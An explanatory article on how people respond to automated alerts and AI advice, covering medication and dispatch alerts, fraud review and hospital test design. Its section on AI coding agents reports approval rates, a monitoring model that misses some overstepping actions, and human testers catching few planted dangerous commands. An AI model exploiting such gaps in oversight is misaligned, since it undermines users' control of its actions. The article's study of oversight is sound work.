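### Medication alerts

Doctors see far more alerts about medicines than about sepsis. Prescribing software checks each prescription against the patient's age, allergies and other drugs, and warns the doctor about possible problems. The doctor can then change the prescription or override the alert by going ahead.

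A large hospital in Seoul designed its alerts to interrupt as little as possible. A coloured message appears under the line where the doctor is typing, and the doctor can carry on without closing it. In *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System*, Yoo, Lee and colleagues (2020) counted 102,887 alerts in the emergency department over 18 months, about 14 for every 100 prescriptions. Doctors overrode 64% of them.

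Doctors were somewhat selective, overriding 52% of allergy alerts but 65% of dose alerts, and 57% of alerts for the most severely ill patients but 69% for the least ill. Junior doctors overrode more than senior ones. *Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate* (Cha, Jung and colleagues, 2020) reports that doctors across the whole hospital overrode 62% of 2.7 million alerts, and cites earlier reports of 49% to 94%. The rate began to climb after about a year, and climbed most among doctors who got the most alerts.

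Overriding a warning can be the right decision. Nanji and colleagues (2014) reviewed a sample of overrides by US doctors treating outpatients and judged about half appropriate. The Seoul studies counted an override whenever the prescription stayed the same, whether the doctor had thought hard about the warning or never seen it.

Dwell time, the number of seconds an alert stays open, helps to separate the two. In *Alert dwell time*, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) calculated it from the logs of 25,965 drug-interaction pop-ups and found a median of eight seconds. The ten most common warnings closed faster than warnings that had appeared only once, apparently because doctors recognised the common ones and stopped reading them. The longest dwell time was 82 minutes, presumably because somebody had walked away, so a long dwell time is weak evidence of careful reading.

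Elias and colleagues (2019) studied the 75 most common pop-up alerts of all kinds at another US health system and found even shorter times. Staff closed 67% of inpatient alerts in under three seconds. Alerts that needed more than one click stayed open for a median of 6.7 seconds, though some of the extra time must have been spent clicking.

A doctor who reads four words a second can read 12 words in three seconds. But the doctor also has to notice the box, decide and find the button, so six or seven words is more realistic. A 25-word reason would go unread in most of these alerts. The reason therefore needs to start with what is particular to this patient, as in "Potassium 5.9 today, this drug raises it", and the name of the warning category can come later or be left out.

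The software can write that line only if it uses the patient's laboratory results. The Seoul system deliberately used only medication data, which kept it simple but limited it to general warnings. A doctor who has seen a general warning 50 times has no reason to read it again. If a hospital makes its alerts less intrusive by using messages that never need closing, it can no longer measure how long each one stayed open, which is one of the few signs of whether anyone reads them.

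Sepsis pop-ups get similar treatment. Silvestri, Kmiec and colleagues (2022), in *Desired Characteristics of a Clinical Decision Support System for Early Sepsis Recognition*, interviewed 15 clinicians in Philadelphia. One had often dismissed a sepsis alert "just to get it off the screen", because it showed only vital signs for a patient the clinician had been following for days. A nurse complained about alerts that went off when a patient's heart rate rose during a walk. Both wanted alerts to give them information they didn't already have.

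### Emergency calls

When someone phones about a person who has collapsed, the dispatcher has a minute or two to recognise a cardiac arrest and start telling the caller how to do chest compressions. In Copenhagen, software analysed the calls and alerted the dispatcher to possible arrests. The alerts included no explanation, but the dispatcher could check them by asking again whether the person was breathing normally.

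Blomberg and colleagues (2021) tested alerts for emergency dispatchers in a randomised trial, *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest During Calls to Emergency Medical Services*. The software processed 169,049 calls and flagged 5,242 as suspected cardiac arrests. For each flagged call, a computer randomly assigned whether the dispatcher would see the alert.

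| | Alert shown | Alert hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Calls the software flagged | 2,581 | 2,661 |
| Confirmed cardiac arrests | 318 | 336 |
| Arrests the dispatcher recognised | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |

The difference could easily be due to chance. This was disappointing, because the software alone detected 85% of arrests, while dispatchers without it detected 77.5%.

The table suggests why so little of that advantage remained. Dispatchers who saw no alert still recognised 90.5% of the arrests that the software flagged, so the software mostly caught arrests that dispatchers were catching anyway. An alert could have helped with only the remaining 32 of 336. Dispatchers who saw the alert still missed 22 of 318, so the alerts prevented at best about a quarter of the misses.

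The whole centre saw only about five alerts a day, so the number of alerts can't explain why dispatchers ignored those 22. But seven in eight alerts were false, and a dispatcher still questioning a caller had no evidence to weigh against what the caller was saying. The trial didn't test alerts that gave a reason, but one such as "caller described gasping, ask about breathing again" might do better, because gasping is a common sign of cardiac arrest that callers mistake for breathing.

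Later studies have mostly run software over recorded calls. In Sweden, Byrsell and colleagues (2021) found that a model recognised 36% of cardiac arrests within the first minute, compared with 25% for dispatchers. Wenstrup and colleagues (2023) tested a model on recorded calls to Copenhagen's medical helpline, and it recognised 63% of strokes, compared with 53% for the call-takers. These results are encouraging, but the model in the 2021 trial with dispatchers also had a similar advantage on recorded calls, and most of it disappeared once dispatchers were involved.

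Amann and colleagues (2022), in *To explain or not to explain?*, used the Copenhagen system as a case study of whether such software needs explanations. They concluded that the answer depends on the setting, the software's role in the decision and who uses it.

### Fraud review

Online shops send doubtful payments to fraud analysts, who approve or decline them. Analysts usually have no fixed deadline, but customers are waiting and the queue keeps growing. Unlike most of the sepsis studies, trials with fraud analysts have changed only the explanation.

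In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus and colleagues (2021) had professional analysts review real transactions in three stages. In the first, the analysts saw only the transaction data. The second added the model's fraud score, and the third added a list of the factors behind the score. Three common methods, including LIME and SHAP, produced the lists.

Analysts were most accurate, and slowest, with the data alone. Adding the score made them faster but less accurate, and adding an explanation recovered only part of the lost accuracy. A comparison of only the last two stages would have shown the benefit of explanations, but not that analysts made better decisions without the model. Whether the time saved was worth the errors depends on the size of the queue and of the payments.

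Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated the experiment in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, under conditions closer to the analysts' normal work. They scored decisions partly by the money at stake, since missing a $1,000 fraud is worse than missing a $10 one, and declining a good customer loses the shop a sale. They found no evidence that any of the explanations helped. The analysts were experienced and knew what fraud looks like, and a list of the model's reasons mostly repeated data already on their screens.

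Both experiments used only a handful of analysts, so they could have missed a small benefit. Newer work in the field mostly studies which transactions to send to which analyst. The public dataset for this, FiFAR (2023), uses simulated analysts, which makes experiments easier to run but can't show how real analysts would use a display.

### Approval prompts in AI coding agents

An AI coding agent writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. Many agents ask for permission before they change a file or run a command. The user sees the proposed change or command, sometimes with a one-line description, and allows or refuses it. The agent does nothing until the user answers, and there is no deadline.

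*Claude Code auto mode* (Anthropic, March 2026) reports that Claude Code users approve 93% of these prompts. That figure alone can't show whether people are careless, because they could be refusing exactly the 7% of requests that are harmful, or refusing at random, which would give little protection. The medication override rates have the same problem in reverse, and solving it requires somebody to judge a sample of the requests independently.

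Another Anthropic report, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), suggests that habits change with experience. New users let the agent work without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They seem to have switched from approving each step to watching and stepping in. Experience may not be the only cause, because people who kept using the tool may have been different from the start.

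Anthropic responded by having its agent ask for permission less often. In October 2025, it described a sandbox, a restricted area in which the agent can use only certain files and network connections but needs no permission to act. In the company's internal use, this cut permission prompts by 84%. At that rate, a user who used to get 50 prompts in an afternoon would get eight, and could spend six times as long on each in the same total time. Plant engineers do much the same when they remove every alarm that needs no response.

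The auto mode of March 2026 has a second model judge the agent's actions and block those that look dangerous or go beyond what the user asked for. Anthropic reported that it wrongly blocked about 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed about 17% of a small set of real overstepping actions. Nobody has published the share of such actions that users catch, so it is unknown whether auto mode does better than a person who approves 93% of prompts. It clearly does worse than a careful reviewer would, and Anthropic presents it as a replacement for having no checks rather than for careful review.

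### What recurs and what does not

In the medication and coding cases, people settled into a default response. Doctors dismissed most warnings because most didn't matter, and developers approved most requests because most were harmless. A message could change that default only if its first few words conveyed something different from the last 50 messages. This is probably also why the TREWS stars, which appeared on every alert, got so little attention.

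The deployments with the best results changed the work around the decision. Duke assigned nurses, RWJBarnabas sent teams out more often, TREWS waited until there was something to see, and Anthropic removed most of its prompts. None of these changes needed a better explanation of the model. Explanations may matter less than designers think, or it may be that hospitals never tried the same system without them. Only the fraud trials distinguished between these possibilities, and they favour the first, at least for experts who already have the data in front of them.

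Experience with the alerts had no consistent effect on how doctors responded. Doctors in Seoul overrode more alerts after a year, while doctors who had recently used TREWS were about 22% more likely to respond to its next alert in time. The number of alerts may explain the difference, as TREWS flagged about one hospital visit in 15 and the Seoul software flagged one prescription in seven. Even with TREWS, doctors were slower to respond after a day with many alerts.

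The settings also differ in what a person can add. Fraud analysts did best without a score, so their own reading of the data was worth more than the model's. The Copenhagen dispatchers missed more cases than the software but raised far fewer false alarms, and combining the two gained almost nothing. A sepsis doctor can examine the patient and see things that no model has access to, and a developer can read the exact command the agent will run.

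## Testing whether the display works

Before launch, a hospital can test what an explanation adds by having its own staff work through past cases in a simulator, with and without the explanation. The EU's data protection supervisor warns that adding a person to an automated decision does not by itself improve outcomes (EDPS, 2025). The test therefore has to measure the quality of the decisions nurses make with the display.

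### Setting up the test

The hospital tests the display with the response nurses who will use it, including those who work nights. It gives them the real limit of 90 seconds. If an unanswered alert on the ward means that nobody visits, it should count as no visit in the test too. The nurses also need other work during the test, such as phone calls and a patient at another bed, because in a quiet room they would have more time to check and the display would probably look better than it is.

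The cases can come from past alerts. Two doctors who have not seen the model's output decide whether each patient needed a visit. The hospital then adds faults to some of the cases, so that some alerts send the nurse to a healthy patient with a loose sensor and others rely on a six-hour-old blood pressure. In about half of the cases with old readings, the advice should still be right. Otherwise the nurses will learn to reject any alert that carries a warning, and will score well in the test for a habit that would harm patients on the ward.

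Each case needs four versions:

| Version | What the nurse sees besides the record |
|---|---|
| No aid | Nothing |
| Advice alone | "See the patient in bed 12 now" |
| Advice with an explanation | The advice, and "Breathing rate up from 16 to 24 since 08:00, see graph" |
| Advice with a provenance warning | The advice, and "Blood pressure 6 hours old, normally hourly: measure again" |

A hospital that plans to show the explanation and the warning together should add a fifth version with both, because one line may draw attention away from the other. The version without an aid is worth including because the fraud analysts in an earlier trial were most accurate with the data alone. For the response nurse, that version tests only the decision about a patient whose record is already open, so it can't show how many patients nobody would have looked at without the model.

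If every nurse uses every version, with different patients each time, the test needs fewer nurses. But a nurse who has just seen ten warnings about old readings will start checking the times of readings on the other versions too. Varying the order spreads this effect across the versions without removing it. Having a separate group of nurses use each version avoids the problem but takes more nurses than many hospitals have.

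### What to record

For the three versions with advice, the main results are the hit rate and the correct rejection rate. The hospital should also report the share of final decisions that were right for all four versions, since a nurse without an aid has no advice to accept. It should report the time taken for the slowest tenth of decisions as well as the median. In the vehicle task, students had five seconds after each mission to rate their workload from 1 to 10. The NASA Task Load Index, a longer questionnaire, suits the end of a session. Harris, Mansikka and Virtanen describe it as a common measure in flight deck testing.

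People can notice an error without acting on it. *EduPanel* (2026) tested how experts responded to an AI system that rates teaching videos. The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the AI's correct ratings. They caught 55% of the largest errors and 29% of the smallest. But they revised their own ratings in only 21% of the cases with a planted error, compared with 17% of the cases where the AI was right. Counting only the revisions would suggest that the experts had noticed almost none of the errors.

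Asking the nurses whether anything was wrong with each alert may prompt them to check more, so it is safer to ask only in the last part of the session and analyse those alerts separately.

### Freezing the simulation

A nurse who accepts a correct alert without looking at a single reading still scores a hit. The Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) can expose this. The simulation stops at an unpredictable moment, the screens go blank, and the nurse answers questions about the patient. The testers then compare the answers with the facts. For the woman in bed 12, they might ask:

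| Level of awareness | Question | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | When did someone last measure her blood pressure? | 08:10 |
| Comprehension | Which reading should you repeat before relying on this alert? | Blood pressure |
| Projection | Where will she be this evening if nobody treats her? | Intensive care, in the judgement of the doctors who reviewed the case |

*Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars* advises asking only about things that matter to the task, in clear questions with plainly right or wrong answers. *Do team and task performance improve after training situation awareness?* describes an intensive care simulation that was paused for 12 to 14 questions at a time, first about five minutes into the case. That is too many questions for a decision that lasts 90 seconds. It would be more practical to ask two or three, drawn at random from a longer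 list, on perhaps one alert in five. The testers should leave the interrupted alerts out of the timing results.

In *Measuring Situation Awareness*, Moens, Lydon and colleagues (2026) reviewed 14 earlier reviews, which covered at least 477 studies and 38 ways of measuring situation awareness. SAGAT had the most evidence behind it. It detected an expected difference in 85.5% of 152 studies, and in 94% of the 64 studies that used it as intended. The best-known alternative, the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), asks questions during the task with the screen still visible and times the answers. It detected an expected difference in 64% of studies.

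These figures come from *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness* (Endsley, 2021), whose author devised SAGAT. They also count agreement with the researchers' expectations, which could be wrong. Reviews disagree about whether SAGAT's freezes disturb people. In one review, none of 11 studies found that SAGAT harmed performance or added to workload, while 6 of 15 found such an effect with SPAM. There is little evidence that SAGAT gives consistent scores.

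### Why ratings are not enough

Moens and colleagues report that people's ratings of their own awareness mostly don't match their answers to SAGAT questions. The ratings seem to reflect confidence and workload instead, and they can also depend on the outcome, since people who happened to do well tend to rate their awareness higher. Asking the nurses how aware they felt, how much they trusted the alert and whether they liked it would be much easier, but it probably wouldn't show how aware they were.

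Trust and usability ratings can mislead in the same way. Tatasciore and colleagues report that students in the vehicle task rated the fuller display higher on both but caught no more of the aid's mistakes. Ratings are still worth collecting to find out whether staff dislike a display enough to avoid it.

### Comparing two versions with d′ and c

Suppose two versions of a display give these results, for an aid that is right 75% of the time:

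| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 90% | 96% |
| Wrong advice accepted | 40% | 55% |
| d′ | 1.53 | 1.63 |
| c | −0.51 | −0.94 |
| Good decisions in 100 | 82.5 | 83.3 |
| Cost of 100 decisions, if accepting wrong advice is ten times as bad as rejecting right advice | 108 | 141 |

As in the vehicle task, d′ measures how well people tell right advice from wrong, and a negative c means they lean towards accepting advice. z is again the distance from the middle of a bell curve. For version A, d′ = z(90%) − z(40%) = 1.28 + 0.25 = 1.53.

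If accepting wrong advice is 10 times as bad as rejecting right advice, version B does more harm than version A, despite its higher d′ and slightly more good decisions. Its users accept recommendations much more readily. In 100 decisions, 75 recommendations are right and 25 are wrong. Version A's users reject 7.5 right ones and accept 10 wrong ones, for a total harm of 7.5 + 10 × 10, or about 108 units. Version B's users reject only 3 right ones but accept 13.75 wrong ones, for a total of about 141. Version B does less harm only if accepting wrong advice is less than 1.2 times as bad as rejecting right advice.

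Rejecting every recommendation would produce a loss of only 75, lower than with either version. At those stakes, neither display is good enough for an aid that is wrong a quarter of the time, and a test that only compared A with B would not have shown this.

*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) sets out the standard formula for the best threshold, which depends on how common errors are and what each kind of mistake costs. For version B, the formula gives a c of about +0.74. At that threshold, users would accept 53% of the right advice and 6% of the wrong advice, at a cost of about 50. Version B's users could therefore do far better by being much more reluctant to accept advice, even if they got no better at telling right advice from wrong. But few people would shift that far just because a trainer asked them to.

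*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) argues for measuring both how well people detect AI errors and how willing they are to object, because a problem with either can let errors through. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) shows that measuring accuracy alone can miss the difference. Its 290 participants judged whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme, with or without help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Accuracy did not clearly differ between the five versions tested, but all three versions with a recommendation made people more inclined to say the theme was there, and the version with an explanation had the largest effect. A version that offered evidence without a recommendation did not clearly have this effect, but people took 48.5 seconds per decision with it, compared with 28.9 for a recommendation alone.

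#### When d′ misleads

The formula for d′ assumes that the evidence varies equally for right and for wrong advice. Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, found that this fails for airport screeners. When they told 31 screeners to be readier to send bags for a second search, d′ fell, although the screeners were presumably no worse at recognising weapons. Bags with a prohibited item probably vary more than harmless ones, since some items are obvious and others are almost invisible. Sterchi and colleagues recommend also reporting a measure that allows for this:

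d_a = √(2 ÷ (1 + s²)) × [z(H) − s × z(F)]

H is the share of real targets that people flag, F is the share of harmless cases that they flag, and s is the spread of the evidence for harmless cases divided by the spread for targets. In a second experiment, with 124 screeners, s was about 0.5.

Wrong advice may vary in the same way, from glaring mistakes to subtle ones. If wrong advice is the target and s is 0.5, version A scores 1.13 and version B scores 0.95, so the ranking reverses. Version A scores higher whenever s is below about 0.8. The 0.5 comes from X-ray images and may not hold for hospital alerts, but testers can estimate s by asking people how confident they are in each decision. A d′ difference as small as the one between A and B should not settle the choice.

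Both measures also fail when somebody makes no mistakes, because z of 0% or 100% is infinite. Tatasciore and colleagues replaced a rate of 0 with 0.5 ÷ n, where n is the number of cases. A nurse who accepted none of five wrong alerts would count as having accepted 10% of them. With so few cases, the correction largely determines the score, so it is better to give each nurse more cases or analyse the group together.

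### How many decisions the test needs

Suppose the hospital wants to know whether a warning raises the correct rejection rate from 50% to 70%. It accepts a 5% chance of seeing a difference where there is none, and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The number of wrong-advice decisions needed for each version is

n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.6 × 0.4) + 0.84 × √(0.5 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.3)]² ÷ (0.7 − 0.5)²

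which is about 93. The 0.6 is the average of the two rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5% and the 80%. Smaller differences need far more cases. Telling 60% from 65% would take about 1,470 for each version.

Only cases with wrong advice count towards the 93. If the aid is wrong once in 20 decisions, the hospital needs about 1,860 decisions for each version, or 46 hours of testing at 90 seconds each. The invented hospital's alerts are wrong about six times in ten, so 150 alerts for each version would be enough to compare overall rejection rates. But a test of the stale-data warning can count only stale cases. If 15 alerts in 100 have stale data, that test needs about 620 alerts for each version, and more if the advice is right in half of the stale cases.

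The formula also treats every decision as independent, although some nurses check everything and others check little. Suppose each nurse makes 60 decisions, three of them on wrong advice, and the correlation between one nurse's answers is 0.2. The number of wrong-advice decisions needed for each version then rises by 40%, to about 130, which takes 44 nurses. Few hospitals have that many response nurses, so several might have to run the test together.

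### Planting more errors

Making the aid wrong more often shortens the test. If the aid is wrong on one decision in four, collecting 93 of its errors takes only 372 decisions. Tatasciore and colleagues chose an aid that was right 75% of the time partly for this reason.

People search less thoroughly for errors when errors are rare. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes experiments in which people found fewer targets when about 2% of images contained one than when half did. They became less willing to report a target, answered "nothing there" faster, and looked at fewer of the objects in each image. Some of the drop in targets found is a change in c, but looking at fewer objects probably also makes people worse at detecting errors.

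*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reports that students missed 51% of cancerous blood cells when only one cell in ten was cancerous. The paper also reports an experiment with 290 users of an app where people label medical images for prizes. One image in five was cancerous, and these images were mixed with others that came with feedback on the right answer. When half of the feedback images were cancerous instead of a fifth, users missed fewer cancerous cells among the other images and raised more false alarms, although one in five of those images was still cancerous.

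People seem to learn from feedback how often to expect a problem. If the nurses never find out during a shift whether an alert was right, they should not find out during the test either. The testers should keep the share of planted errors the same in every version, so that the comparison is fair even if all the correct rejection rates are too high. They could also test a small group at the real error rate to see how far the rates fall. A hospital could use the effect in training, with sessions in which half the advice is wrong and the nurses learn the answer each time. That would probably make them catch more errors on the ward, but also reject more good alerts.

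### Whether long tests cause overreliance

A test with hundreds of similar decisions may cause the carelessness it is meant to measure. Zhang, Tong and colleagues, in *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?*, note that experiments on AI advice often give people 20 to 50 tasks in a row. They had 47 people read 50 short biographies and pick each person's occupation, with help from an AI that was wrong once in every five tasks. For people who did all the tasks in one sitting, the trend line for how often they accepted wrong advice rose from about 47% in the first five tasks to about 60% in the last five. Time per task fell from about 24 seconds to about 10.

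Zhang and colleagues also had some people do the tasks in ten short sessions at least an hour apart. If fatigue caused the overreliance, these people should have done better, but they accepted slightly more wrong advice on average. Many found the repeated sessions annoying, and each group had only about a dozen people, so the experiment can't separate boredom from growing trust in the AI.

A much larger test supports the same conclusion. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes 1,053 paid testers who approved or refused a coding agent's requests. Researchers planted one clearly dangerous command in each session. Testers refused it 13.6% of the time, with the rate falling from about 17% early in a session to 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic published the figures to promote an automatic alternative to human approval. The testers also had little to lose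 because they weren't working on their own projects, so developers might do better with their own files.

When work consists of long runs of similar decisions, such as baggage screening or approving an agent's commands, the test should also measure the decline. The response nurse gets about 31 alerts a day with other work in between, so 60 alerts in 90 minutes would be unrealistic. Spreading them over several shifts would help, and the testers should space the planted errors evenly so that they can see whether nurses miss more of them over time.

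### Students, crowd workers and experts

Most of the experiments on displays used students or people recruited online, who have little at stake and are not responsible for patients. Some of their results may carry over to professionals better than others. Benk and Miller found that people who knew more about the task were better at it, but a recommendation lowered their threshold as much as it did for others. The experts who checked the AI's ratings of teaching videos missed more than half of the planted errors. Expertise seems to improve sensitivity (d′) more reliably than it corrects bias (c).

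Transparency has generally helped experts too, but Tatasciore and colleagues point out that experts in realistic settings often supervise a system and step in when necessary, while students in the laboratory accept or reject one recommendation after another. The students in the vehicle task also learned after each mission whether they had been right, and nurses often don't get that feedback.

Laboratory results are a reasonable guide to which designs are worth testing, but they don't reliably predict how many seconds or percentage points a hospital will gain. Testing with students first is a sensible, inexpensive way to discard bad versions. The final choice between versions still requires testing with nurses.

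People also tend to get much less from an aid than they could in principle. If a person and an aid make unrelated errors, the best possible combination has a d′ equal to the square root of the sum of their squared d′ values, so 1.5 and 2.0 would give 2.5. *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* (2022) compared people with several such benchmarks and found that, with an aid that was right 93% of the time, they did about as well as somebody who followed the aid on a random half of the bags and ignored it on the rest. This is a useful lower standard for a hospital. If nurses do no better, the display is probably not helping them decide when to trust the alert.

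### Checking after launch

Behaviour can change once the novelty wears off, so the hospital should keep measuring. The software can record most of what it needs, though each record has an innocent explanation as well as a worrying one:

| What the software records | Worrying sign | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Time the alert stays open | Under five seconds for a 20-word line | The nurse has just seen the patient |
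| How often nurses open the details | No more often when there is a warning | The graph on the alert was enough |
| Share of alerts accepted | The same for a 25% risk as for a 60% risk | Going is right in both cases |
| Answers to planted errors | Nurses catch fewer each month | The planted cases have become harder |

As with coding agents, an approval rate is weak evidence that people check the AI's work unless testers also plant errors or have someone independent review a sample. In Anthropic's later figures, users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the agent's plans, which suggests that they read some of what they are asked to approve.

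Airports have planted errors in live work for years, using software that projects pictures of guns, knives and bombs onto the X-ray images of real bags. Many countries require it. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) report that screeners at one airport caught 88% of these items. At many airports, screeners who fall below a minimum detection rate must retrain and pass a test before they go back to work.

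But the screeners also judged 34% of the planted images unrealistic, for example because the item passed through a shoe or lay where no terrorist would hide it. The share was 65% for loose items in trays and 8% for bags. A screener could learn to spot the fakes and score well without getting better at finding weapons. A nurse would likewise spot an invented patient with an unusually thin record, so planted alerts should come from altered copies of real past records.

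A hospital could show an alert with a planted error during a shift and cancel it as soon as the nurse answers, so that nobody walks to an empty bed. It should do this only when no real alert is waiting, so it will learn more about quiet hours than busy ones. Twenty planted errors a month would take about half an hour of nursing time. If nurses normally catch 70%, they would catch nine or fewer in a month by chance only about once in five years, so a result that low should prompt a closer look. If their real rate fell to 50%, they would catch nine or fewer in about two months out of five, and the hospital would typically notice the drop within two or three months.
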